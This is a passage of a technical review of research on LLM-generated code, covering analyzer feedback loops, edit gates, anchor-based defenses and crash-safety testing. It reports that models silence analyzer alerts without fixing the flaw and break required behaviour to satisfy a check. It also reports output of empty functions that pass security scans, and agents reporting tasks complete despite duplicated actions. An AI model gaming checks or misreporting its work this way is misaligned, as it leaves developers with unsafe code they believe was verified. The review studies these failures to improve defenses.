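| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 89.5% | 72.6% | 18.3× | 18.0× |
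| PromSec | 44.7% | 77.6% | 59.4% | 24.1× | 23.3× |

Steering, patching with Bandit, and Self-Refine all improved significantly on the baseline. They differed from each other by about two tasks out of 73, too few to rank them. All three made more programs secure but broke some that had worked. With Steering, the share of secure programs rose by 23 percentage points, the share of working programs fell by 14, and the share that were both secure and working rose by 12.

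Self-Refine achieved nearly the same result without an analyzer, which means much of the improvement does not depend on the alerts. The alerts' main advantage is lower token use. The baseline used 445 output tokens per program, Steering about 760, patching with Bandit about 4,400 and Self-Refine about 8,100. These figures exclude input tokens, which would add more to the totals for methods that repeatedly send the model its complete program.

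The order changes for time, because the repeated analysis slows a fast model down. DeepSeek took 2 seconds per program without guidance, but about 19 with Steering and 16 with Bandit patching. Qwen2.5-72B took about 20 seconds without guidance, so the analysis mattered less. It took about 34 seconds with Steering and about 160 with Bandit patching. These times also depend on how busy the servers were.

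The study shows less clearly why Steering did better than Comment, which lowered DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs. Steering puts the alert in the prompt and can restart the whole program. It also includes a recommended fix for each rule, which GPT-5.2 wrote before the experiment, so some of Steering's gain may come from another model's security advice. The study also didn't test a prompt that simply asks for secure code, so it can't separate the effect of a specific alert from that of a general reminder.

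DeepSeek may also have had an advantage on this benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote the tasks in the 101-task version of RiskyPy and judged whether the small model's solutions worked. If it did the same for the 73 tasks in this study, they may suit it unusually well. This would affect comparisons between models more than comparisons between strategies.

On SecEvalPlus, Steering raised DeepSeek's share of programs that were both working and secure from 31.4% to 34.8%, which is not a significant change. On BaxBench, no strategy beat DeepSeek's baseline of 38.9%, and Steering lowered the share to 28.6%.

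Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any strategy on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering raised Qwen2.5-72B's share of secure programs from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share of working programs fell from 82.6% to 62.6%, so the share that were both secure and working fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. The 14-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, so a fivefold increase in size within this family made little difference. DeepSeek differs from the Qwen models in size, developer and release date, and the study can't show which of these differences matters.

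Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found a similar loss with two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B. When they asked the models to repair code that Bandit had flagged, the share of programs without Bandit alerts rose from 10% to 53% for Qwen3-4B and from 5% to 59% for Seed-Coder-8B. The share of working programs fell by about half, from 57% to 30% and from 72% to 38% respectively.

### Two scores for the same programs

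Four of the strategies pass the analyzer's alerts to the model: Comment, Steering and the two versions of patching. Testing each with three models on RiskyPy gave the 12 comparisons mentioned earlier. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two comparisons, Steering and patching with Bandit, both with DeepSeek.

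A larger sample would probably not have made the two scores agree, since the share of programs that were both working and secure fell in seven of the other ten comparisons.

With Semgrep patching, the number of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B programs that worked and raised no alerts rose from 13 to 34 out of 73, but the number that worked and passed the independent security tests fell from 23 to 20.

Part of the explanation is that between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs were already secure. Removing the alert from one of these programs improves the analyzer's score without making the program safer. Breaking a program can also affect the two scores differently. If a revision breaks a secure program that had a false alarm, the independent score loses one success, but the analyzer's score stays the same because it had not counted the program as a success before. Most working programs in the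 baseline had alerts, so a loop could break many of them without lowering the analyzer's score.

Counting alerts without testing whether programs work is even more misleading. In the same example, Semgrep patching reduced the share of flagged programs from 74% to 1.4%, but 52% of all programs had no alerts and did not work. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found this problem in other methods for securing generated code. For a file-handling task, one method produced only the import statements and the function's header. This code passed every security check because an empty function has no vulnerabilities.

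### Silenced alerts and fixes that break the program

Lunghi and colleagues also tracked individual alerts under Steering. For each program and each rule that had interrupted it, they compared the new program with the baseline program for the same task. They classed an alert as solved if the baseline program was insecure and the new one worked, was secure and no longer triggered the rule. They classed it as silenced if the new program worked and no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure.

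Together, these two outcomes cover every case in which the baseline program worked but was insecure and Steering removed the alert without breaking the program. DeepSeek had 92 such cases across the three benchmarks, and 28 of the programs (30%) were still insecure. Most such programs from the Qwen models were still insecure (20 of 35 for Qwen2.5-72B and 9 of 10 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B).

The oracle tests the whole program, so a model may have fixed the flaw that Semgrep flagged but left another one. The counts are therefore an upper limit on how often a model only disguised the flagged flaw. In either case, someone who relies on the loop gets an unsafe program that passed the check.

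Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering. The table gives the net effect for the six that did so most often, calculated as the share of alerts that Steering solved minus the share where it broke the program. The number of cases is in parentheses.

| What the rule flags | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | +28 (99) | +3 (99) | −6 (33) |
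| Running text as code with eval | +64 (33) | −33 (63) | −32 (19) |
| Loading stored objects with pickle | +42 (12) | −21 (14) | −50 (6) |
| Running a command through the shell | −2 (45) | −4 (48) | −28 (18) |
| Requesting a web address chosen at run time | −4 (73) | no cases | no cases |
| A server open to the whole network | −23 (78) | −16 (82) | −26 (27) |

The XML rule guards against malicious files that make Python's standard parser use up the computer's memory. The defusedxml package blocks such files and offers nearly the same functions, so the model can often fix the problem by changing only the import.

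The function eval runs any text as Python code. A calculator might use it to work out a formula such as "2*(3+4)", but a user could also type a command that deletes files. To remove eval, the model has to write code that reads the formula and applies each operation. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 alerts about eval without breaking a program. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23 programs.

The researchers conclude that fixes confined to one place work best, which fits the difference between the XML and eval rules for the Qwen models. But DeepSeek did better on eval than on XML, so the kind of fix matters mainly for weaker models. The evidence for the XML rule is also limited outside DeepSeek. In 99 cases from three runs over the same tasks, Qwen2.5-72B solved nine alerts and broke six programs. It silenced another 17 XML alerts without solving them.

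### Obeying an alert that contradicts the task

BaxBench tells the model to write a server that listens on the address 0.0.0.0, which means that it accepts connections from any network. The server runs in a container, and the tests connect from outside. A Semgrep rule flags this address because it can expose a server by accident. Models typically responded by changing the address to one that only accepts connections from within the container:

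```
required by the task    app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
after the alert         app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)
```

The new version starts normally and raises no alert, but nobody can reach it. In 83 cases, the rule interrupted Steering on a task for which the baseline application worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Two of the three models never kept the address.

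The benchmark's attacks also fail when the server can't be reached, so a drop in successful attacks doesn't by itself show that the applications are more secure. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that an attack could exploit fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%. Patching with Bandit had a larger effect because the model rewrote the address in nearly every application. No attack succeeded, but only 2.4% of the applications worked.

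The table of rules understates this damage. For the server rule, the researchers recorded 18 programs that Steering broke with DeepSeek, but the number of working applications fell by 45 over the three runs. Most of the difference probably arises because the researchers classify a case as "did nothing" whenever the baseline program was already secure, even if the new version no longer works.

Models do not always remove the code that triggers an alert. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that requests a web address supplied by the user, which another Semgrep rule flags. DeepSeek kept this behavior in 53% of the cases. On BaxBench, Comment, which gave the model Semgrep's message but no recommended fix, also left more applications working than Steering did. With Comment, 68% of DeepSeek's applications worked and 35% still had a Semgrep alert. Both figures were slightly higher than in the baseline,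 which suggests that the model usually wrote the required address again.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that models can be skeptical of alerts when their task is to review code. They gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from an analyzer, some of which were false. A false note that a safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

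The server alert is harder to dispute because the server does accept connections from any network, and only the task description shows that it should. Steering also deletes the flagged line and prompts the model for a replacement, whereas a reviewer only has to give a verdict. Liu and Gao's results do support one of Lunghi and colleagues' conclusions, that an instruction in the prompt is not a reliable safeguard. The instruction that worked best in Liu and Gao's first tests told models to treat the analyzer's assurances as claims to verify, but it failed when they repeated the test on new data.

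### Deciding which alerts to send

Lunghi and colleagues recommend using analyzer feedback only with capable models, and sending only alerts that have a clear fix in one place. They say they can't draw firm conclusions about nine of the 11 rules in the study, so a developer would have to test each rule on the model they plan to use. The experiments also cover only single Python files and models without agent tools. With such tools, a model could run its program and detect that the server can't be reached.

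Such tools don't guarantee a secure repair. *SecProbe* (2026) tested coding agents on 353 tasks that involved finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The best combination of model and agent software, which used GLM-5.3, fully passed 28% of its runs, and GPT-5.6-Sol reached 26%. Average scores between 51 and 76 out of 100 show that agents often repaired part of the problem.

The researchers recommend that alerts contradicting the task be removed before the model sees them. This is simple for the server rule, because the developer knows in advance that the application has to accept outside connections. It is harder when the conflict depends on the individual program. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system that classifies each warning as true or false, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. In one of its examples, an analyzer warned about a field that appeared to be unused.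 The fix suggested in the analyzer's documentation would have broken the program, and a later version of the analyzer detected the false alarm.

Lunghi and colleagues also suggest requiring the model to respond to an alert by either fixing the code or explaining from the task description why the flagged behavior is necessary. They did not test this, and a model that can dismiss false alarms can also dismiss real ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) measured this risk on warnings about the Linux kernel. When language models decided which warnings to drop, they discarded 11 to 18 of the confirmed bugs (28% to 45%). In an alternative method, the model only wrote a small program that set up the relevant part of the kernel code, and an analyzer then determined whether the reported error was possible. Depending on the model, this method removed 49% to 64% of the false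 alarms and no confirmed bugs.

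## Ten rounds of editing with a static analyzer as gatekeeper

The loops in the previous sections stop once a program passes the check. In practice, people then ask for new features, more speed or simpler code, and with each request the model may damage protections that already worked. One response is to use a static analyzer to reject any edit that adds an alert.

### Revision without a check

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla and colleagues measured how repeated editing affects the security of code. A model revised C and Java programs for ten rounds under each of four prompting styles, producing 400 versions. The researchers looked for vulnerabilities with several analyzers and by hand. Agyekum and Santos report in *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) that the number of vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6% after five rounds.

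In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) assembled 24 short programs, half in Python and half in Java, for tasks such as logins, database access and file handling. Every program started with working protections and a set of tests. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, which gave 96 chains of edits. In 43.7% of the chains, Semgrep reported more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

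| Request | Chains with more vulnerabilities | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 52.8% | 79.6 |
| Improve the code (no specific goal) | 44.5% | 60.5 |
| Improve performance | 38.2% | 40.6 |
| Improve security | 28.6% | 36.4 |

Even requests to improve security often ended with more alerts. Similarly, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) found in *SlopCodeBench* that instructions about code quality gave agents a cleaner first version but didn't slow the later decline in maintainability. Some of the increase in Chen and colleagues' table may be false alarms, since a longer program gives an analyzer more code to flag.

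Security tests that don't depend on an analyzer also show the largest losses when features are added. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) turned single requests into three-step conversations that ended with the same requirements. Claude Opus 4 wrote a correct and secure program for 51.9% of the single requests. The share fell to 30.8% in conversations that added features and to 47.7% in those that requested restructuring. Much of this loss came from programs that no longer worked. Among working programs, the insecure share rose from 20% to 32% with added features and stayed at about 19% with restructuring.

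Repeated revision works better when each round has a narrow purpose. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), repeated requests for better security reliably fixed severe problems such as unparameterized queries, but were less reliable for design questions such as session timeouts. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports clearer gains for repairs within one file than across a project, where later rounds often dealt with side effects.

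Agyekum and Santos tested a feedback loop on Terraform files, which describe the servers, storage and permissions that a cloud provider should set up. The loop returned alerts from the analyzer Checkov for up to five rounds of revision. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% after three rounds and then barely changed. But in 13.8% of 5,968 runs, at least one check that had passed in one version failed in the next.

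The 13.8% figure is hard to interpret because one check can cover several resources. If one of two storage buckets loses its encryption, the encryption check both passes and fails. The figure includes such cases, but it also includes checks with mixed results in both versions, where nothing may have changed. Counting only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere gives 3.3%, but this leaves out cases like the bucket's. Under the broader count, revisions counted as breaking a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others.

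### What the gate changed

Chen and colleagues then compared several defenses using GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Their analyzer gate ran Semgrep after each edit and rejected the edit if Semgrep reported new vulnerabilities.

Chen and colleagues counted Semgrep's critical and high-severity alerts in the first and last versions of each chain. They also had Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in the gate, review both versions and count security problems such as missing defensive code. If Claude's count rose, they said the chain had latent, or hidden, degradation.

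| Defense | Worse by Semgrep's count | Worse by the reviewer's count | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Analyzer gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Analyzer and test gates | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

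The analyzer gate's 0% is guaranteed because the gate rejects any edit that adds an alert, so the last version can't have more alerts than the first. But the reviewer found hidden degradation in 20.8% of the chains with the gate and 12.5% without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gate increases hidden degradation, and Agyekum and Santos cite this as an established result.

### Twenty chains against twelve

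Chen and colleagues don't state how many chains they ran for each defense. Semgrep's 11.5% and 9.4% match 11 and 9 chains out of 96, which is also the number that 24 programs and four kinds of request produce. On this basis, hidden degradation occurred in 20 chains with the gate and 12 without it. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives:

z = (0.208 − 0.125) / √[0.167 × 0.833 × (1/96 + 1/96)] ≈ 1.55, so p ≈ 0.12

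If the gate had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in eight. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives p = 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the gate's effect runs from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 19.

The reviewer may have examined only 48 of the 96 chains, which would make the evidence even weaker. All seven of the reviewer's percentages match whole numbers out of 48. If the reviewer had examined all 96 chains, all seven counts would have to be even, which is unlikely by chance. With 48 chains, the comparison would be 10 against 6, with p = 0.27.

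These calculations treat the chains as independent, although four chains start from each program and both defenses ran on the same programs. A paired test could give a higher or lower p-value, but it requires the results of individual chains, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

The paper's explanation for the increase is that the model may take a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. But chains with the analyzer gate changed slightly fewer lines than unprotected ones. Chains with the test gate, which involves no scan, had even more hidden degradation, and chains with both gates had no more than the unprotected chains. Chance could easily produce such an irregular pattern.

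The experiment therefore doesn't show that the gate causes hidden damage. It still gives reason to distrust the 0%, because the reviewer found new problems in about a fifth of the chains that Semgrep rated no worse than before. This fits the analyzers' low recall described in the previous section. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared an analyzer loop with picking the best of several independent programs, using the same number of model calls, and found a similar gap. The loop did better only on the analyzers' own issue counts, and a model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested.

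Chen and colleagues' reviewer is also a language model. Comparing its reviews of two versions cancels out a constant tendency to report too many problems but doesn't remove random variation. If the reviewer lists four problems in the first version and five in the last, the chain counts as degraded even if the two versions are equally safe. The researchers confirmed three example cases by hand and describe the measure as an indicator of trends.

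Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. The reviewer also counted reliability problems, which increased in at least 62.5% of DeepSeek-V3's chains in each of the six task categories. The overall figure for the same model is 46.9%, but an overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category.

### Damage that no alert reports

The three confirmed cases show what a gate on new alerts can miss. Simplified versions of the code might look like this:

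```
validation deleted
  before   name = validate_user_input(form["name"])
           cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
  after    cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (form["name"],))

errors discarded
  before   except ConnectionError as error: log(error); raise
  after    except: pass

permission check bypassed
  before   check_permission(user); delete_record(id)
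  after    if admin_shortcut: delete_record(id)
           else: check_permission(user); delete_record(id)
```

When a user asked GPT-5-Nano or another of the tested models to simplify a database program, the model deleted the function that validated the input. The program still sent the input as a parameter, which prevents SQL injection, so Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new. But the deleted function was a second layer of defense that might have rejected malformed or extremely long input.

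When asked to optimize performance, a model replaced specific error handling with an empty handler, which discards every error. OpenStack's *B110*, a page of Bandit's documentation, describes a rule for this pattern and explains that an unusual number of errors can be a sign of an attack, so a program should at least log them. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* documents the same rule in another analyzer, Ruff. Chen and colleagues' statement that the edit matched no known rule therefore doesn't hold for analyzers in general. However, OpenStack's sample alert has low severity, so a gate that counts only critical and high-severity alerts would ignore it.

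In the last case, a user asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model added a path that skipped the permission check. MITRE catalogs this weakness as missing authorization (*CWE-862*). According to GCVE's online copy of the catalog, *Common Weakness Enumeration*, static analysis can help by detecting common ways of writing authorization checks. But the code alone often doesn't show who should be allowed to delete a record.

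Most analyzer rules describe code that must not appear, so deleting code leaves them less to match. Data-flow rules are a partial exception, because they can raise an alert when an edit removes the last safeguard between user input and a dangerous operation. In the validation example, one safeguard remained, so the analyzer raised no alert.

A rule about what must remain compares the new version with the old one, and deleting any protective element violates the rule. Because the rule only preserves what was already there, nobody has to specify in advance which attack each element prevents, but the rule also can't protect a program that never had the necessary check.

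### Requiring protective code to survive

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS applies such a rule. It borrows its structure from counterexample-guided synthesis, but without the proof that no violation remains. Before each edit, the system collects the program's protective elements, which Chen and colleagues call anchors. It finds them in several ways:

- It searches for functions with names such as validate_ or sanitize_ and records their parameters and return types.
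- It starts from dangerous operations, such as running a database command, and traces the data back to the user's input. Functions along the way that test a condition or raise an error become anchors, even if they have unusual names such as isSafePath.
- It looks for protective patterns in the code, such as parameterized queries and lines that raise a permission error.
- It adds general requirements for the type of task, for example that every database query must use parameters.

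The model then proposes an edit, which has to pass four gates:

1. The program passes all its tests.
2. Semgrep's critical and high-severity alerts don't increase, and a risk score per thousand lines rises by no more than a set margin.
3. The numbers of added and deleted lines stay within a limit.
4. The anchors are still present. The system rejects an edit outright if a critical anchor is missing, asks for another attempt if a high-priority one is missing, and only warns about the rest.

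When the system rejects an edit but allows another attempt, it sends the model a report of what went wrong and where. If the model runs out of attempts, the system keeps the old version. The system also stores lessons from failed edits for later rounds, such as not to delete functions with "validate" in their names. The model can ask to move an anchor if the new code offers the same protection.

Anchors for functions and patterns caught the deleted validation and the empty error handler. The administrator shortcut needed a stronger rule, because the permission check was still in the file, so a search would have found it. The system required every path to a sensitive operation to pass through a permission check.

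With the full system, the reviewer found hidden degradation in 2.1% of chains, either 2 of 96 or 1 of 48. The improvement over the analyzer gate is significant with either total (p < 0.01). Compared with either no defense or the combined analyzer and test gates, the improvement is significant with 96 chains (p = 0.01) but not with 48 (p = 0.11). The combined gates are the closest comparison without anchors, but this comparison doesn't isolate the anchors' effect because the full system also adds the limit on edit size and the stored lessons.

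Chen and colleagues did test versions with some parts removed, but they report no reviewer results for them. They do report what the protection cost:

| Version | Edits rejected | Tasks completed | Successful retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 100% | n/a |
| Gates without anchors | 41.7% | 72.4% | 20.8% |
| Gates and anchors, no stored lessons | 52.1% | 66.2% | 23.2% |
| Full system | 38.9% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

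The full system left almost a quarter of the tasks unfinished. This probably helped its security results, because a rejected edit can't damage the program. But it doesn't fully explain them, since the combined analyzer and test gates allowed fewer changed lines than the full system and still had more hidden degradation.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) isolated the effect of a simpler requirement, that files added by a proposed change must still exist after the repair. Wynter planted violations of project rules in 25 proposed changes to open-source software. Coding agents then tried to fix the violations using findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker from Wynter's own company. When the file requirement was on, CodeAssure also reported missing files to the agent. The table shows results from 125 runs per model and setting. A working repair compiles and keeps the new feature.

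| Model | Feature removed, requirement off | Feature removed, requirement on | Working repairs, off | Working repairs, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 runs | 7 runs | 54% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 runs | 2 runs | 70% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 runs | 0 runs | 85% | 93% |

The gain in working repairs was significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Fable, and the requirement raised the average cost by 13% to 42%. The requirement usually led the agent to rewrite the code and keep the feature, unlike a gate that only blocks.

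The requirement didn't cover deletions inside a file. In two of the proposed Python changes, the planted violation was a forbidden import that a validator depended on. Some agents deleted the validator along with the import and kept the rest of the file. With the requirement in place, this happened in 8 of the 70 Python repairs that had passed Wynter's initial scoring.

Chen and colleagues' function anchors would detect the deletion of a validation function, but they record only a function's name, parameters and return type. A model could keep all three and change the body so that the function accepts any input. Unless another anchor covers the body, detecting that change would require a test that submits invalid input.

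## Crash tests for code that updates a database

A check that runs a program can catch faults that matching patterns in the code can't, but its result also depends on the environment where the program runs. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) measured this dependence in code that has to survive a crash.

Their opening example is a function that a language model wrote for an online shop. To refund an order, the function adds the order's total to the customer's credit and then marks the order as refunded. A simplified version might look like this:

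```
def refund(conn, order_id):
    order = load_order(conn, order_id)
    if order.status != "paid": return
    add_credit(conn, order.customer_id, order.total)

(the server stops here)
    set_status(conn, order_id, "refunded")
    conn.commit()
```

The function passes every functional test. Suppose that the order total is 50 and the server restarts between the two writes. An operator sees that the refund failed and starts it a second time. The outcome depends on how the shop opened its database connection:

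| Connection mode | Before | After the crash | After the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | credit 0, paid | credit 0, paid | credit 50, refunded |
| Autocommit | credit 0, paid | credit 50, paid | credit 100, refunded |

In autocommit mode, the customer gets the money twice.

### Transactions and autocommit

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all, even if the program crashes partway through (*Database transactions*, in the documentation for Django, a Python web framework).

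In its default mode, Python's sqlite3 library opens a transaction before the first insertion, update or deletion, and the changes become permanent when the program calls commit. In the refund example, the crash comes before that call, so the database discards the credit and the second run starts from the original data. In autocommit mode, each change becomes permanent as soon as its statement runs, unless the program starts a transaction itself with BEGIN. The credit therefore survives the crash, but the order still has the status "paid", so the second run adds the credit again.

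The function receives its connection from its caller, and nothing in the function shows which mode the caller chose. Both modes are common. Django uses autocommit by default, but its standard test class wraps each test in a transaction. A program can therefore run inside a transaction in tests but not in production.

Python also has a construction that looks like a transaction but may not be one:

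```
looks safe    with conn:
                  add_credit(...)
                  set_status(...)

is safe       conn.execute("BEGIN")
              add_credit(...)
              set_status(...)
              conn.execute("COMMIT")
```

According to Python's documentation, a "with conn:" block commits or cancels a transaction that is already open, but it doesn't open one. This makes no difference in default mode, because the first write inside the block opens the transaction, but in autocommit mode the "with" statement has no effect.

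### Stopping the program before each write

Mahmud and colleagues wrote 24 tasks of the kind a developer might give a coding assistant, such as transferring money, importing customers or sending queued emails. Eleven tasks involve only a database, five involve only files, and eight change a database and also have an outside effect, such as sending an email. Ten models wrote the programs. The researchers ran six of them, local code models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They used the other four, which were mostly larger and newer, through online services (API models).

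The plain version of each prompt doesn't mention crashes. Other versions add one sentence, which says that the code will run in production, asks for crash safety, or (for database tasks) states that the connection is in autocommit mode. With ten samples per model, task and version, this produced 9,100 programs. The test harness, the software that runs and crashes them, works as follows:

1. It runs the program normally and checks the result. Only working programs go further.
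2. It runs the program again and stops it just before a database statement, a commit, a file change or an email. It repeats this for every such call, up to 40 per program. In a loop, it uses the first, middle and last repetition.
3. It inspects the data for half-finished changes, such as money that has left one account but not reached the other.
4. It reruns the program with the same arguments, as an operator would, and checks whether the work is complete and whether anything happened twice.
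5. For database tasks, it does all of this in both connection modes.

A program is unsafe if some crash leaves the data half-updated in default mode. It is safe by accident if this happens only in autocommit mode, and safe by design if it happens in neither mode. For eight tasks whose purpose includes finishing interrupted work, a rerun that fails or repeats an action also counts against the program.

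The main study ran 202,401 crash scenarios, about 22 per program. Some programs built supposedly unique identifiers from the clock, so they looked safe when the rerun came within the same second and unsafe when it came a second later. To keep verdicts stable, the harness simulates the time and reruns every program ten simulated minutes after the crash. Two people judged 48 of the cases without seeing the harness's evidence, and both agreed with its verdict on 43. The disagreements in the other five were about how to apply the definitions, for example whether a leftover file that no record refers to counts as damage.

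### Passing because of the library

Given the plain prompts, the models wrote 1,092 working database programs that never left data half-updated after a crash in default mode. In autocommit mode, 54% of them left data half-updated (95% confidence interval 41% to 66%). The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. All of these programs worked in autocommit mode when nothing crashed, so ordinary functional tests would have missed the difference.

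The harness tests the same program at the same crash points and changes only the connection mode, so harder tasks or weaker models can't explain the gap. In default mode, the test measures the program and the library together. The published shares imply that a crash test in default mode alone would catch only a little over 40% of the database programs that can leave data half-updated in at least one mode.

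The way a program handles transactions largely determines the result:

| Transaction control | Share of working database programs | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 42% |
| "with conn:" block | 12% | 73% |
| Explicit BEGIN or similar | 19% | 0% |

A human reviewer would probably mistake the "with conn:" block for a transaction, and an analyzer that only checks for the block would make the same mistake.

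Many programs fail even in default mode when the library provides no transaction. On the database-only tasks, 8% of working programs were unsafe, compared with 60% on tasks with an outside effect and 68% on file tasks. sqlite3 also opens no transaction when a program adds a column to a table, and on a database task that required this, 98% of the local models' working programs were unsafe.

A transaction can't undo a sent email either. In a typical failure, the program sends an email and crashes before recording that it did, so the rerun sends the email again. The prompt mentions that the email service accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets the service ignore repeated requests, but many programs didn't use it.

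Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found similar duplicates when agents called such services themselves and the connection failed. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so its report couldn't have replaced a check.

The 54% applies to one database library, one programming language and a set of tasks that the researchers chose. They expect the method to work elsewhere, but they don't expect the exact rates to hold. A model without tools wrote each program in a single answer. An agent that tests its own code might do better, but if it tests in default mode, it will get the same misleading pass.

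### Asking for crash safety

The wording of the prompt changed how often the working database programs left data half-updated in autocommit mode:

| Prompt | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 54% |
| Mentions production | 73% | 43% |
| States that the connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
| Asks for crash safety | 52% | 27% |

Stating that the mode was autocommit made no significant difference for the local models. Their results were about the same with a placebo, a note of the same form that named the default mode instead. For the two API models in this test, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, naming autocommit lowered the unsafe share by 32 percentage points more than the placebo did.

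The direct request asked for data that stays consistent after a crash and for a program that is safe to rerun. It helped both groups, but the local models followed only part of it. Across all 24 tasks, the share of working programs that repeated an action fell from 18% to 0.3% for the API models, but only from 33% to 29% for the local models. The share of the local models' programs that worked also fell, from 77% to 72%.

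Even strong models often leave out protections that nobody requests. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra for database commands that had to respect rules such as a limit of five students per adviser. None of the 60 commands checked the rules when the prompt didn't state them. With the rules in the prompt, 55 of 60 included some check, but 40 of those 55 skipped forbidden changes without raising an error.

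### Repairing 265 unsafe programs

Mahmud and colleagues then tested whether feedback could fix the code. They took 265 unsafe programs that the local models had written from the plain prompts, at most two per model and task. Each of the ten models tried to repair all of them with three kinds of feedback:

- The requirement alone: the process can stop at any point, and testing has shown that the code doesn't handle this.
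- The requirement and the crash scenario that failed.
- The requirement and a diagnosis from a simple static analyzer, such as "commit() is called inside a loop".

A repair counted as successful only if the program worked and passed every crash scenario in both modes, with no repeated actions. If a repair failed, the model got new feedback and a second attempt. The table shows the share of successful repairs and, in the last column, the share of first-round repairs that no longer worked at all.

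| Model | Requirement alone | With failing scenario | With diagnosis | After two rounds | No longer worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 96% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 98% | 94% | 98% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 88% | 86% | 97% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 89% | 88% | 95% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48% | 51% | 52% | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32% | 38% | 43% | 47% | 12% |
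| Seed-Coder-8B | 32% | 40% | 39% | 47% | 23% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 35% | 35% | 38% | 48% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 27% | 38% | 35% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 3% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 24% |

In one round, the API models repaired 85% to 98% of the programs, while the local models repaired 1% to 52%. Qwen3-Coder-30B and Gemma 4 are similar in size but repaired 29% and 97% on average, so size doesn't explain the gap. Gemma 4 still repaired 86% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

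This scoring is harder to satisfy than Bandit's in the patching loops. A model that fixes only the reported crash point still fails if another crash damages the data, and rearranging code to avoid a pattern doesn't help. The harness can still miss faults, because it tests a limited number of crash points and doesn't simulate a power failure or a second crash during the rerun.

Between 13% and 34% of the local models' repairs also introduced a kind of failure that the original program didn't have, compared with 0% to 7% for the API models. All 265 programs were originally unsafe, so the experiment didn't measure how often repairs damage safe code. That rate matters if a check raises false alarms, or if a developer skips the crash test and sends every program to a strong model for repair.

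The researchers also compared repairing a program with writing a new one from the prompt that asks for crash safety. On the same tasks and by the same standard, the API models succeeded in 87% to 97% of repairs and 59% to 81% of fresh attempts. The local models succeeded in 4% to 50% of repairs and 1% to 38% of fresh attempts. Every model except Qwen3-Coder-30B did better with repair.

Revision has a clearer advantage here than in the general comparisons at the start of the report. One likely reason is that the unsafe programs already worked, so the model could build on them, although a typical repair still changed 37% to 77% of the lines, depending on the model. Differences between the two prompts may also explain some of the gap, since the repair prompt described the danger in other words and added that testing had found a failure.

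### What a detailed failure report adds

Across all ten models, the static diagnosis raised the success rate by an average of 4.9 percentage points over the requirement alone (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.1), and the failing scenario raised it by 3.2 points (0.8 to 5.7). The intervals overlap too much to show that the diagnosis is better than the scenario.

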